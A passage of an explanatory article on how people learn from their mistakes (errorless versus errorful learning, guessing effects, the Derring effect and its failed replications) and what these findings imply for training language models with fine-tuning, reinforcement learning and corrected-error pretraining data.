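# Learning from errors in people, and what it implies for training language models on their mistakes

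## What learning from an error means for a person and for a language model

Learning from errors is the change in a learner's behaviour that follows a mistake and its consequences, such as a correction or a bad mark. Psychologists have studied it since the end of the nineteenth century, when Edward Thorndike watched cats escape from puzzle boxes by trial and error. Later researchers asked what a learner should hear after a mistake, what punishment does, and whether teachers should prevent mistakes or allow them. Janet Metcalfe reviewed the evidence on that last question in 2017.

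The same questions now come up for large language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model produces text one piece at a time, using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set those weights by training, and much of the training material is now the model's own attempts at problems, including failed ones. People who design or defend such training often cite findings about pupils or laboratory animals. The comparison is sometimes sound, but sometimes only the words match, because computer scientists took "reward" and "reinforcement" from psychology and use them for something narrower.

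### What can follow a mistake

Suppose a pupil says that the capital of Australia is Sydney. If the teacher answers only "no", the pupil has received a verdict and knows only that the answer was wrong. If the teacher says "no, Canberra", the pupil has received corrective feedback, which includes the right answer. An explanation also gives a reason, for instance that Sydney and Melbourne were rivals and the country built a new city as a compromise. The teacher might instead take five minutes off the pupil's break. Psychologists call such a consequence punishment if it is unpleasant or takes away something good, and if it makes the response less frequent afterwards.

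Classroom feedback can mix evaluation with punishment. A red cross in the margin marks an answer as wrong, and for a pupil who minds red crosses it may also be a punishment. But Barto (2003), in *Reinforcement Learning in Motor Control*, points out that feedback which merely evaluates a performance "need not involve pleasure or pain". For language models, a "penalty" is only an update that lowers the probability of an output the model produced, so evidence about how scolding affects children doesn't automatically apply to it.

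### The delta rule

One piece of arithmetic turns up in both fields. A learner has an expectation, something happens, and the expectation moves part of the way towards what happened:

change = learning rate × (outcome − expectation)

The difference in the bracket is the prediction error, and the formula is called the delta rule. Suppose a learner expects an action to succeed with strength 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1. The action fails, so the outcome is 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the change is 0.1 × (0 − 0.8) = −0.08, and the new expectation is 0.72. A second failure lowers it to 0.648, and after ten failures it is about 0.28. The steps get smaller because each failure surprises the learner less. A learner who started with an expectation of 0.2 would have lowered it by 0.02 after the first failure.

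Psychologists arrived at the rule by trying to explain an effect called blocking. Leon Kamin found in the 1960s that if a rat has already learned that one cue, such as a light, predicts an outcome, it learns little about a tone added to the light, however often the tone and outcome occur together. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained this with a 1972 model. In their version of the rule, the expectation is the sum of what all the cues present predict. Because the light already predicts the outcome in full, the prediction error is zero and the tone gains no predictive value.

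In *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, Siegel and Allan (1996) describe applications of the model well beyond research on rats. They discuss an experiment in which Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower had people diagnose invented patients. Patients with one symptom were equally likely to have a common disease or a rare one, yet people who saw that symptom diagnosed the rare disease more often. A simple neural network that learned by the delta rule made the same mistake. Siegel and Allan also note that the delta rule and the Rescorla-Wagner rule are mathematically equivalent.

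Animal learning and machine learning resemble each other, and their study has a shared history. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes how Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the Rescorla-Wagner rule in the 1980s to events that unfold over time, and how their method became a foundation of reinforcement learning in computers. In the 1990s, neuroscientists found a signal closely resembling the method's error term in monkeys. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons they recorded fired more at an unexpected reward, fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive, and did not react to a fully expected reward.

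The rule is still a simplification, at least for animals. Dudhabhate and Costa list cases that the Rescorla-Wagner model cannot explain, including the finding that exposure to a cue with no outcome slows later learning about it. A mouse study from February 2026, *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found that the learning rate rose in proportion to the time between rewards, so fitting more trials into the same period produced no more learning. In ordinary language model training, by contrast, an update has the same effect whether it comes a second or a week after the previous one.

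### Which way to change

In the example above, the learner had to get only one number right, and that number could only go down. Most skills have more than one dimension, so it matters a great deal whether feedback includes the direction of the change needed.

Researchers who study movement have worked out most carefully what it means to learn from an error. If a dart lands to the right of its target, a thrower who sees which way it missed and by how far can turn the body or adjust the wrist, which is error-based learning. If the thrower is blindfolded and a friend calls out only "hit" or "miss", the thrower has to vary the throw and keep whatever works, which is reward-based learning. Wolpert, Diedrichsen and Flanagan (2011), in *Principles of sensorimotor learning*, call success and failure "inherently unsigned" signals and say that learning from them tends to be slow because each attempt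 yields less information.

"Unsigned" can mislead here, since a score in model training may well be −1. The sign of a score shows only whether to do the same thing more or less often, not what to do instead. With two options, a negative score for one also identifies the other as the alternative, but a language model chooses among many thousands of possible next pieces of text at every step.

Training often has to rely on a score because nobody knows the right answer. Barto describes a simulated arm that had to reach for points in space, controlled by six numbers that shaped the forces at its joints. The target position was known, but nobody knew which six numbers would move the hand there, so the program had no right answer to copy. It tried values at random around its current best guess, received a score for each reach, and became reasonably accurate after a few thousand movements. A single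 score also doesn't show which part of a long performance deserves credit or blame, which Barto calls the credit assignment problem.

Scores can improve a throw in ways that directional errors cannot. Wolpert and colleagues observe that error-based learning makes no further corrections once a thrower's misses average out to zero. The thrower can still learn from success and failure to throw more steadily or with less effort.

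In the laboratory, the two kinds of learning can produce similar changes in behaviour. Izawa and Shadmehr (2011), in *Learning from Sensory and Reward Prediction Errors during Motor Adaptation*, had people move a hidden hand towards a target while the experimenters gradually rotated the relation between hand and cursor, up to 8 degrees. One group saw the cursor throughout. The other saw no cursor and learned only whether each reach had succeeded. Both groups shifted their reaches by nearly the same amount, 7.63 degrees with the cursor and 7.49 without it. But the reaches of the success-or-failure group were more variable, and their learning carried over less to targets in neighbouring directions. The group that saw the cursor also changed its sense of where the hand was, by nearly 9 degrees, while the success-or-failure group did not.

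The experiment shows that two groups can perform equally well even though they have learned differently. The same could be true of a model that reaches the same benchmark score under two training methods. The experiment does not refute the claim that learning from scores is slow. The rotation was introduced in small steps, and the group without a cursor still succeeded on 76 per cent of trials, so its members never had to search from scratch. A sudden rotation would have been a harder test.

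### How a language model learns

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In its initial training, called pre-training, the model goes through an enormous body of text, and at each position the training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows. Cross-entropy loss measures the mismatch as minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual token. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.3 gives a loss of about 1.2.

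The program then changes the weights to reduce the loss. To work out how, it computes a gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in the raw score behind each token's probability. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) gives the gradient for each token as the predicted probability minus the target. The target is 1 for the token in the text and 0 for all the others.

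Suppose a model is completing the sentence "The capital of Australia is", where each city name is one token, and it gives Sydney a probability of 0.6, Canberra 0.3, and all other tokens 0.1 combined. The training text continues with "Canberra". The gradient for Canberra's score is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, for Sydney's it is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6, and for the rest it totals 0.1. Training moves against the gradient, so Canberra's score goes up in proportion to 0.7 and Sydney's goes down in proportion to 0.6. This is the delta rule again, outcome minus expectation, applied to every token at once. It is also error-based learning as motor scientists use the term, because the signal gives both a direction and a size for every option.

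Supervised fine-tuning is further training on chosen answers, typically an expert's solutions to problems, with the same loss as pre-training (*Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, 2025). It is the closest equivalent to telling a person the right answer, but it differs in two ways. A pupil who is told "Canberra" has just answered "Sydney", whereas in ordinary supervised fine-tuning the model has not attempted an answer. It receives the expert's text token by token, and its only "error" is the probability it gave to other tokens. The loss is also stricter than a teacher would be, because it treats every other wording as wrong, even though, as Xie and colleagues point out, the token in the training text is rarely the only acceptable one.

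Reinforcement learning is the counterpart of being given a score. The model writes whole answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest form, in which a checking program gives a correct answer +1 and an incorrect one −1, and every token in the answer receives that same number. If a solution goes wrong only in its last line, the correct lines before it also get −1, which is an example of Barto's credit assignment problem. The checking program may use a stored copy of the right answer to compute the score, but the model receives only the score.

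Most methods train on the advantage, which is the raw score, or reward, minus a baseline. In a common method, group relative policy optimisation, the baseline is the average reward across the model's answers to the same question. Suppose the model writes eight answers, of which two are correct, and correct answers earn 1 and the others 0. The baseline is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, and where the lost probability goes depends on what the model already favoured. The original method also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, which here would give about 1.73 and −0.58. A widely used variant omits this division, according to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

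The average plays the same role as the expectation in the delta rule. A success counts for much more on a hard question that the model rarely gets right than on one it nearly always gets right. If all eight answers fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, much as Kamin's rats learned little about the tone.

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are mathematically similar. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats fine-tuning as a special case of reinforcement learning, with the advantage fixed at 1 and the text taken from a fixed collection. In practice, the two differ in who wrote the text and whether training can penalize it. Training examples that the model has just produced itself are on-policy, and those from any other source are off-policy. Fine-tuning lowers the probability of wrong tokens only as a by-product of raising the probability of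 the right one, while reinforcement learning can lower the probability of a specific answer that the model gave.

Neither method has a special place for an explanation. A trainer can include one in the text that the model learns to reproduce, or put it in the model's input. The second option is in-context learning, in which text in the input changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights. A chatbot told that Australia's capital is Canberra can use the correction for the rest of the conversation, because the sentence is now part of the input it predicts from. A new conversation starts without the correction unless the software saves it and inserts it again. The closest human equivalent is perhaps working from a note, though a person usually remembers some of the note the next day.

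### When a human finding tells a trainer something

Shared arithmetic makes it tempting to carry results straight from people to models. Four questions help to decide whether a given result will survive the move:

1. Is the finding robust in people?
2. What mechanism explains it?
3. Does the model have that mechanism, or one that does the same work?
4. Has anyone tested it directly in models?

A finding carries over from people to models when all four answers are favourable. It carries over in part when the model has only some of the mechanism or the tests agree only under certain conditions. If the model lacks the mechanism, the argument relies on a similarity that doesn't exist, however strong the human evidence is. If a transfer is plausible but nobody has tried it, it is untested rather than false.

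The results of the reaching experiment differ in how well they apply to language models. A bare score teaches less per attempt than a directional error because it contains less information. This argument does not depend on having a brain, so it should hold for models too. The change in where people felt their hand to be does not carry over in the same way. Izawa and Shadmehr attribute it to a system that predicts the sensations a movement will produce, and a language model that only writes text has no hand to locate.

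In the reaching experiment, learning from success and failure spread less widely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reports the reverse for language models, with training on scores derived from human preferences generalising far better across domains than fine-tuning on example answers. A trainer reasoning by analogy from the reaching experiment alone would therefore have wrongly expected reinforcement learning to generalise more narrowly than supervised fine-tuning. The two results do not strictly conflict, since one concerns targets up to 30 degrees away and the other concerns new kinds of task.

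## Whether to prevent errors or allow them

A trainer has to decide whether to let the learner make mistakes before deciding what should follow them. In errorless learning, the trainer arranges the task so that the learner rarely or never goes wrong. In errorful learning, the learner tries first, often fails, and then receives the right answer. American psychologists and teachers long preferred errorless learning. Memory research since the late 2000s has mostly favoured errorful learning, at least for healthy people learning meaningful material.

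### The case for prevention

The behaviourist B. F. Skinner trained rats and pigeons by rewarding small steps towards the behaviour he wanted, and he tried to keep them from making mistakes along the way. Metcalfe explains in The Hechinger Report's *Getting errors all wrong* that Skinner expected a mistake to become entrenched, so that the trainer would then have to erase it.

In the 1950s Skinner applied this idea in schools with his teaching machines. A machine showed the pupil one short item at a time. The pupil wrote an answer and then uncovered the right one. The steps were small enough that pupils nearly always answered correctly. To learn to spell "manufacture", for instance, a pupil first copied the word, then filled in missing letters, and finally wrote the whole word without help.

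Interference theory gave memory researchers a reason to worry about errors. *Unraveling the benefits of experiencing errors during learning* (Mera, Rodríguez and Marin-Garcia, 2021) explains that, under this theory, a wrong answer competes with the right one when the learner later tries to recall it. Correcting an error would then leave the learner with two answers in memory, instead of the one left by simply studying the right answer.

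In 1963 Herbert Terrace, a former student of Skinner's, gave the classic demonstration that learning can happen without errors. He taught pigeons to peck a key when it was red but not when it was green. Only pecks at red earned food, and pecks at green counted as errors. In the usual procedure, a bird practised pecking the red key for a long time before it saw the green one at full brightness, which it then pecked many times before it learned to stop. Terrace introduced the green key almost at once, but at first it was dark and stayed on for only a few seconds. Pigeons seldom peck a dark key. He then used a method known as fading, gradually making the key brighter and leaving it on for longer until it differed from the red key only in colour.

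Birds that went through the whole procedure hardly ever pecked the green key. If Terrace introduced the green key late, or presented it at full strength from the beginning, the birds made errors. Afterwards, the birds that had learned with errors showed what Terrace called emotional responses to the green key and sometimes pecked it in bursts, while the errorless birds did neither.

Terrace concluded that a learner doesn't need errors to learn a discrimination. That is a much weaker claim than Skinner's, since errors can be unnecessary without being harmful, and the experiment did not test people or memory for facts. Later accounts have blurred the difference between the two claims. For example, a passage quoted in Learning Subwiki's *Errorless learning* lists Terrace among those who thought that a wrong answer makes future errors more likely.

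Later experiments contradicted another of Terrace's conclusions, that the green key meant nothing in particular to a bird that had never pecked it in error. The experimenters repeated the fading procedure and then tested the birds on a range of colours, with food now and then to keep them pecking. Most errorless birds pecked least at the colour they had learned to leave alone, so they had learned something about it. Terrace probably missed this because his test gave no food and the birds hardly pecked at anything.

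Fading also depends on knowing in advance what the wrong response will be and how to make it unattractive. That is easy with two coloured keys, because the wrong one can be dimmed, but a teacher who wants a class to understand fractions has no equivalent way to make wrong answers unattractive.

### Guessing before seeing the answer

If Skinner was right, a learner who guesses wrong and then sees the right answer should remember it less well than one who only studied it. Ordinary school tests can't show whether this is true, because the questions pupils get wrong are mostly hard ones, whose answers they would remember badly anyway.

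Kornell, Hays and Bjork (2009), in *Unsuccessful retrieval attempts enhance subsequent learning*, avoided this problem by choosing questions that almost nobody could answer. Two experiments asked about invented facts, such as which peace treaty ended the Calumet War. Four more used pairs of loosely related words, such as "whale" and "mammal". For some pairs, people saw the first word alone and guessed the second before seeing both. For the others, they saw both words from the start. The few correct guesses were excluded. With both kinds of material, people remembered the answers better if they had first guessed wrong.

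The word-pair experiments also kept the total time equal. People either had eight seconds to guess and then five seconds with the pair, or studied the pair for 13 seconds without interruption. Those who guessed remembered the right answer better, even though they saw it for less than half as long. Scientific American's *The Pluses of Getting It Wrong* reports a gain from guessing of about 10 per cent, both straight after study and after a delay averaging 38 hours.

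Other researchers have found the same benefit with trivia questions, definitions, translations and passages of text. Mera and colleagues cite studies that found it in five-year-olds, children aged 11 to 13 and healthy older adults. In the 2017 review *Learning from Errors*, Metcalfe argued from this literature that schools had been too anxious to prevent pupils' errors. Metcalfe et al. (2024) likewise conclude that, when corrective feedback follows an error, research has largely failed to support the old fear that the error will become entrenched.

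However, Barbie Huelser and Metcalfe found in 2012 that wrong guesses helped people remember pairs of related words but not pairs of unrelated ones. Grimaldi and Karpicke (2012) also found that guessing improved later recall for pairs like "tide" and "beach" but not for pairs like "pillow" and "leaf". If someone sees "pillow" and guesses "bed", the guess has no connection with "leaf".

Neither experiment shows whether the answer's connection to the first word or to the guess matters, because when the two words of a pair are unrelated, the guess is nearly always unrelated to the answer too. Andrée-Ann Cyr and Nicole Anderson separated these connections by choosing the answer after the guess. Someone who saw "band" and guessed "drum" might learn that the answer was "guitar", which is close to the guess, or "rubber", which isn't. People remembered the close answers better, but they remembered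 even unrelated pairs better with a guess than without one. Rosalind Potts and David Shanks also found that guessing helped even with rare English words and Basque translations whose meaning nobody could have worked out.

The type of final test may explain part of the disagreement. Potts and Shanks gave a multiple-choice test, in which people only had to recognise the right answer. When Tina Seabrooke and colleagues asked people to produce the answer from the cue, the benefit of guessing disappeared for unrelated material. They concluded that guessing had strengthened memory for each word without strengthening memory for the link between them, but pupils usually need that link in an exam.

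Timing may also matter. The usual view is that the answer has to come soon after the guess, and Mera and colleagues count *When and Why a Failed Test Potentiates the Effectiveness of Subsequent Study* (Hays, Kornell and Bjork, 2012) among the work that supports it. Kornell later found that when the answer was delayed, a wrong guess still helped with trivia questions but not with word pairs.

These guesses may also differ from real mistakes. Someone who says "ocean" when the experimenter had "mammal" in mind has not misunderstood anything about whales. Mera and colleagues point out that real errors may involve different emotions and motives from guesses, which could affect how well people learn the correction. A pupil who has believed for years that Sydney is the capital of Australia must also overcome an old belief, which most of these experiments do not test.

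Learners rarely notice that making errors helps them. Huelser and Metcalfe asked people which method had worked better, and most chose study without errors, even though they had just recalled more after guessing. Students in a 2020 survey by Steven Pan and colleagues said they disliked making errors while learning, although they tried to learn from them. Asking students which kind of lesson taught them more is therefore a poor way to decide whether to prevent errors or allow them.

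### Why a wrong guess might help

Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms for why making errors can help learning. Which one is correct affects where else the finding applies, because the benefit might depend on remembering one's own error or on being surprised, and these require different kinds of learners.

According to the mediation account, a wrong guess helps people remember the answer by linking it to the cue. Someone who saw "taste", guessed "tongue" and then learned that the answer was "mouth" can later go from "taste" to "tongue" to "mouth". This would explain why guessing works best with related material. The account also implies that richer and more relevant guesses should help more, but when Courtney Clark gave people the chance to make such guesses, they remembered no more than before.

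Search set theory is similar, except that the guess itself plays no part in later recall. Searching for an answer activates a group of related words, probably including the right one, so that word is already partly active when the feedback arrives. The theory has no good explanation for a benefit from guessing Basque translations, where the search could not have reached the right word. A search should also strengthen the paths to wrong answers, so the theory needs an extra assumption. Some of its supporters suggest that the mind suppresses those paths after the correction.

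The recursive reminding account attributes the benefit of errors to memory for events. The learner stores the guess and the correction as a single episode, roughly "I said tongue, and it turned out to be mouth", so remembering the guess also brings back the right answer. As the account predicts, Metcalfe and Huelser reported in 2020 that people remembered the right answer better only when they could also recall their original error. But in two earlier experiments, Metcalfe and colleagues asked people for two or three answers to each question, and people were as likely to know the right one when they left out their old error as when they included it. The results may differ because people in the earlier experiments were asked for whatever came to mind, while those in the 2020 study were told to recall their errors. The 2020 result is also uncertain support for the account, because a person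 who seems to remember saying "tongue" may only be thinking of it again for the same reason as the first time.

A fourth proposal draws on reconsolidation, an idea from research on how the brain stores memories. Recalling a memory may make it unstable for a while, and a correction that arrives during that time could overwrite it. But if the correction replaced the error, people should forget their wrong guesses. In Cyr and Anderson's experiment, participants recalled their wrong guesses more often than the right answers. The idea is also hard to apply to the Calumet War, because nobody had an old memory of it to overwrite.

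Prediction error is the explanation most closely linked to the delta rule. The learner expects one answer and gets another, and the surprise draws attention to the correction. This fits the finding that people often correct confident errors best. It fits the results for unrelated pairs less well. "Leaf" after "pillow" should be at least as surprising as "beach" after "tide", but Grimaldi and Karpicke found a benefit only for related pairs. It also isn't obvious why people would be surprised that a wild guess about an imaginary war was wrong.

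No single account explains all the results. Mediation and search set theory do not easily explain the benefits for unrelated material, while prediction error and recursive reminding are hard to reconcile with the experiments that found no such benefits. More than one mechanism could be at work, and different tests may detect different ones.

### Learners who may do better without errors

The strongest evidence for preventing errors comes from people with severe memory loss. In 1994 Alan Baddeley and Barbara Wilson taught words to people with amnesia and to healthy younger and older adults. In the errorful condition, the experimenter gave the first letters of a word and let the person guess wrongly before supplying it. In the errorless condition, the experimenter supplied the word straight away. The people with amnesia learned much better without errors, and the difference was larger for them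 than for the healthy groups.

The usual explanation involves two kinds of memory. Explicit memory is the conscious recollection of facts and events, and amnesia damages it badly. Implicit memory works without recollection and makes a response more likely because the person has made it before. A healthy learner who says "quick" and hears that the word was "quote" can remember the correction the next time. An amnesic patient may keep only the tendency to say "quick". Skinner's fear is justified for a learner like this, who doesn't remember that "quick" was wrong.

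Therapists have built methods on this reasoning. *Memory rehabilitation* (Gopi, Wilding and Madan, 2022) describes the method of vanishing cues, in which the therapist shows a patient a whole word, then removes a letter after each right answer and puts one back after a wrong answer. The method is much like Skinner's lesson on "manufacture", although therapists use it because they think it draws on the patient's intact implicit memory.

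The results are less clear in dementia, where explicit memory also declines. *Structured relearning of activities of daily living in dementia* (Voigt-Radloff, de Werd and colleagues, 2017) reports the REDALI-DEM trial, which randomly assigned 161 people with mild to moderate dementia to errorless or trial-and-error training at home. Each participant chose two everyday tasks they could no longer manage alone, such as making a telephone call, and had nine one-hour sessions over eight weeks. In the errorless group, the therapist demonstrated every step and intervened at the first sign of a mistake. In the other group, the patient tried alone for the first ten minutes, and the therapist then helped with questions and, if necessary, spoken instructions.

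The researchers expected errorless training to work better. Raters watched videos of the tasks at week 16 without knowing which training each patient had received, and both groups had improved by about the same amount. The improvement was still there at week 26. The researchers had planned the trial to be large enough to detect even a small difference, so errorless training is unlikely to have a big advantage in this setting. A difference in severity may explain why the result differs from Baddeley and Wilson's, since people with mild or moderate dementia can often still recognise their mistakes. The trial-and-error patients also received a good deal of help, so the trial mostly compared early help with late help rather than with no help.

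Healthy people sometimes do better without errors too. Scheper, Brazil and colleagues (2020), in *Prevention is better than cure*, had 128 younger and older adults learn where 20 everyday objects were in an on-screen chest of 25 drawers. One group searched for each object, and the program set in advance how many wrong drawers they would open first (zero, two, three, four or five). The other group put each object in a drawer of their choice, which then counted as correct. In a later test, the younger adults who had searched misplaced 7.7 objects on average, compared with 5.0 for those who had chosen the drawers. Among the older adults, the averages were 17.5 and 13.0.

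Something other than errors may explain the difference between the two groups, possibly that the errorless group chose the locations themselves. Within the searching group, people remembered an object no worse after five wrong drawers than after none. If errors had impaired memory, the objects found at the first attempt should have been easier to remember. The task is also very different from the one with "whale" and "mammal", because a wrong drawer has no meaning that could lead to the right one.

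Sports trainers and physiotherapists have a separate argument for preventing errors. They argue that frequent errors lead the learner to test conscious rules about the movement, which takes up working memory and makes the skill less automatic. Someone who learns to putt from very close to the hole, and moves back gradually, misses less often than someone who starts far away.

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effects of errorless motor learning* (Wong, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) covers 29 articles with 1,509 participants. In the 14 experiments that measured success at the task, errorless training beat errorful training by an average of 0.506 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.31 to 1.32, so the difference was not statistically significant. (The abstract gives the average as 0.0506, which must be a slip, since 0.506 is the middle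 of the interval.) Results varied so much between experiments that a new one could plausibly favour either method strongly.

The average for learners with impairments was 0.80, which was significant. It rests on four studies, mostly of children with intellectual disability or autism learning to throw or bowl, and one of adults learning to fit an artificial leg. The amnesia explanation does not obviously apply to those adults. The average for people without impairments was 0.39, with an interval from −0.78 to 1.56. Since that interval contains the whole plausible range for the impaired group, the review does not establish that impaired learners gain more than others.

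Wong and colleagues found a larger overall effect, 0.85, for accuracy, meaning how far a movement was from its target. The effect fell to 0.36 but remained significant when they left out two studies with a high risk of bias. Only one of the 31 experiments in the review had a low risk of bias, and the reviewers rated the certainty of all their evidence as low or very low. A coach can conclude little more from the review than that there may be a modest benefit for aiming.

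### A language model trained on corrected errors

The language-model experiment closest to the human ones is in *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024). It tested whether a model would reason better if its pre-training text contained mistakes followed immediately by corrections. The mistakes could be expected to do harm, because pre-training raises the probability of the text it uses, so a model trained on wrong steps might learn to produce them.

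They generated artificial school mathematics problems about things like the number of backpacks in a film studio. Each quantity depended on others, so a solution had to compute them in a workable order. The typical mistake was to start on a quantity before computing the ones it depended on, which was easy to produce on purpose. At the start of each step in a solution, a program inserted a quantity that could not be computed yet with a fixed probability, the error rate, and followed it with a marker that meant "go back" and then the correct step.

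All the models trained on the same number of tokens. Since the mistakes and markers took up space, the models with more errors in their text saw fewer problems. They still did better:

| Error rate in the training text | Accuracy across all tests (%) | Accuracy on 23-step problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.8 | 78.3 |
| 0.05 | 93.3 | 78.8 |
| 0.1 | 94.9 | 81.7 |
| 0.2 | 96.2 | 88.3 |
| 0.4 | 96.4 | 90.2 |
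| 0.5 | 97.5 | 94.5 |

The last column covers the version of the problems in which the training examples needed at most 15 steps, so the models had to go well beyond what they had seen. The errors helped most in this version.

The feared side effect was small. On average, a model trained at an error rate of 0.2 went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem, and one trained at 0.5 went back between two and four times. Ye and colleagues also tried masking, which leaves the wrong words out of the loss so that the model reads them but does not learn to produce them. Masking barely changed accuracy, which at an error rate of 0.5 averaged 97.7 per cent with it and 97.5 per cent without.

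At an error rate of 0.2, the next step is correct 80 per cent of the time. Even at 0.5, each correct step can be more probable than any wrong one, because the errors are spread over many possibilities. Suppose two possible next steps are correct and eight are wrong. Each correct step then has a probability of about 0.25 and each wrong one about 0.06. A model that usually writes its most probable continuation will usually choose a correct step, although half of the steps at such points in its training text were wrong.

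The errors had to be of a suitable kind. Real solutions don't come with a program that knows every possible mistake, so Ye and colleagues tried making errors by taking a later step from the correct solution and inserting it too early. This raised average accuracy to 95.5 per cent at an error rate of 0.1, but at 0.5 accuracy fell to 74.6 per cent, far below that of the model trained without errors. A later step is sometimes acceptable earlier in a solution, so the training text probably included retractions of correct steps.

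Teaching a model to correct errors after pre-training proved difficult. Ye and colleagues took a model trained only on error-free solutions and fine-tuned it on text with corrections, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. With the smallest sets of added weights, the model's average score fell to 85.2 per cent, and with larger sets it ended close to where it had started. Fine-tuning all the weights on a large amount of corrected text worked, but it took as much compute as pre-training again.

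The same model, trained on error-free data, already contained information about its own mistakes. A small classifier reading its internal state identified with 99 per cent accuracy whether a quantity was ready to compute, although it caught only about 60 per cent of the model's mistakes. When the researchers used such a signal to make the model delete a bad step and try again, accuracy on the hardest problems rose only from 78 to 80 per cent. Detecting a mistake was evidently much easier than correcting it. The researchers suggest that correction requires the model to reorganise its computation, which a light adjustment can't achieve, but they did not test that explanation.

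In a controlled 2024 experiment, Ye and colleagues trained models only on artificial puzzles. They recommend putting corrections into pre-training rather than fine-tuning, based on a comparison of these two ways of learning from fixed text. They did not try reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, so the experiment can't show that a model has to learn self-correction during pre-training.

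This experiment is also a poor match for the ones on guessing, because there the learner made the error, while here a program made it and the model read about it. People seem to benefit much less from somebody else's errors. The kind of improvement differed too, since people who guessed about "whale" became better at recalling one word, while the model became better at solving new problems and recovering from a bad step.

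A closer copy of the human experiment would ask a model for a guess and then train it on the right answer. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the guess would have no effect if the trainer discarded it, because producing a guess does not change a model's weights. Guessing does change a person, whether through the search for an answer, surprise at the right one or the memory of having guessed. A guess can affect the model only if the trainer keeps it in the training text or uses a score for it in the update.

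The argument for prevention applies in part to language models. A model that trains on uncorrected errors is somewhat like Baddeley and Wilson's patients, since it becomes more likely to repeat a response that nothing marks as wrong. This is a reason to keep uncorrected mistakes out of the text a model learns to imitate. In the puzzle experiment, the "go back" marker and the correct step gave the model the information that the patients could not remember. The case for including corrected mistakes rests on results like those of Ye and colleagues, not on the human evidence that guessing first improves memory.

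## Choosing whose errors to train on, and how many

People in the guessing experiments made their own mistakes, while the model in the puzzle experiment of Ye and colleagues was trained on mistakes made by a program. A trainer can take errors from the learner, from somebody else, or from a program that inserts mistakes into correct answers. The program is the easiest source to use, because the location of each mistake and its correction are already known. The trainer also has to decide how often the learner should fail, which usually means choosing how hard the problems should be.

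### Other people's errors

Grimaldi and Karpicke (2012), in *When and why do retrieval attempts enhance subsequent encoding?*, tested whether a wrong guess helps only because it brings a related word to mind. If so, a wrong word chosen by the experimenter should help just as much. Before people saw a pair such as "tide" and "beach", they studied a different pair that supplied a competing word. Unlike guessing, this did not improve later recall.

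Teachers do use other people's mistakes, though. An erroneous example is a worked solution with a mistake in it, which pupils may have to find, explain or correct. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) combined 177 effect sizes from 42 papers that compared such examples with correct ones or with ordinary problem-solving. Pupils given erroneous examples did better by 0.136 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The benefit was larger when pupils had to explain the error or received an explanation of it.

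Dieterich, Rumann and Rodemer reviewed 40 studies in the same year. According to the summary in UMPI's *Wrong answers, right learning*, they found that the benefit depends on the prompts and feedback given with the error, the complexity of the task and what the pupil already knows.

So people can learn something from other people's errors, but not much on average. The meta-analysis doesn't show how much more pupils would learn from their own errors, because its comparison groups saw correct examples or solved problems.

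### Errors made on purpose

A learner can also make a mistake deliberately, while looking at the right answer. *The Derring Effect* (Wong and Lim, 2022) reported that this works very well. Students in Singapore studied definitions from a neuroscience textbook, such as "astereognosis is the inability to recognize objects by touching and feeling them". With one method, they copied the sentence but put in a plausible error, such as "looking at", then crossed it out and wrote the correct words. With another, they crossed out the error but didn't correct it. With a third, they copied the sentence correctly, underlined a key idea and rewrote it. They had 12 minutes for ten definitions with each method.

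On an immediate test, the students recalled an average of 5.13 of the ten definitions they had deliberately written with errors and then corrected, 4.29 of those they had written with errors but not corrected, and 2.31 of those they had copied. Recall was 1.30 standard deviations higher for corrected errors than for copying, which is a very large effect for a study technique. In two further experiments, making deliberate errors also worked better than writing a correct paraphrase and thinking of a real-world example.

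*Erring on the Side of Caution* (Mera, Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues, 2024) reports two failed attempts to reproduce the effect. In the first, which followed the original experiment closely, 45 students in Southampton recalled 38.3 per cent of the definitions after deliberate errors and 38.1 per cent after copying. The second was run online and used trivia facts, because plausible errors are easy to invent for them. Participants recalled 71.0 per cent after deliberate errors and 72.1 per cent after copying. The researchers' Bayesian analysis found that the results of each experiment were at least five times more likely if the effect did not exist than if it did.

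Each replication had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.43 standard deviations, so it would almost certainly have detected one of 1.30. Mera and colleagues add that the original data were not available even on request, that Wong and Lim excluded a tenth of their participants for not following instructions without giving further details, and that their effect was 2.6 times as large as the well-established benefit of taking tests. Mera and colleagues also allow for a cultural explanation, since students in Singapore may be more used to learning from errors and may invent better ones.

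The dispute is unresolved. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Yap, 2025), a conference poster, reported three experiments with 316 people in which deliberate errors improved memory if they competed closely with the right answer. Yap works at the National University of Singapore, where the effect was first found, so it still needs to be reproduced by an independent group. Until then, the effect is a poor basis for advising pupils and an even weaker one for deciding how to train models.

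If the replications are right, a plausible reason is that someone who guesses and is then corrected may be curious about the answer or surprised by it, while someone copying the answer from a sheet can be neither. Mera and colleagues suggest that an error may help only if it opens a gap that the correction fills.

### Inserted errors and a model's own

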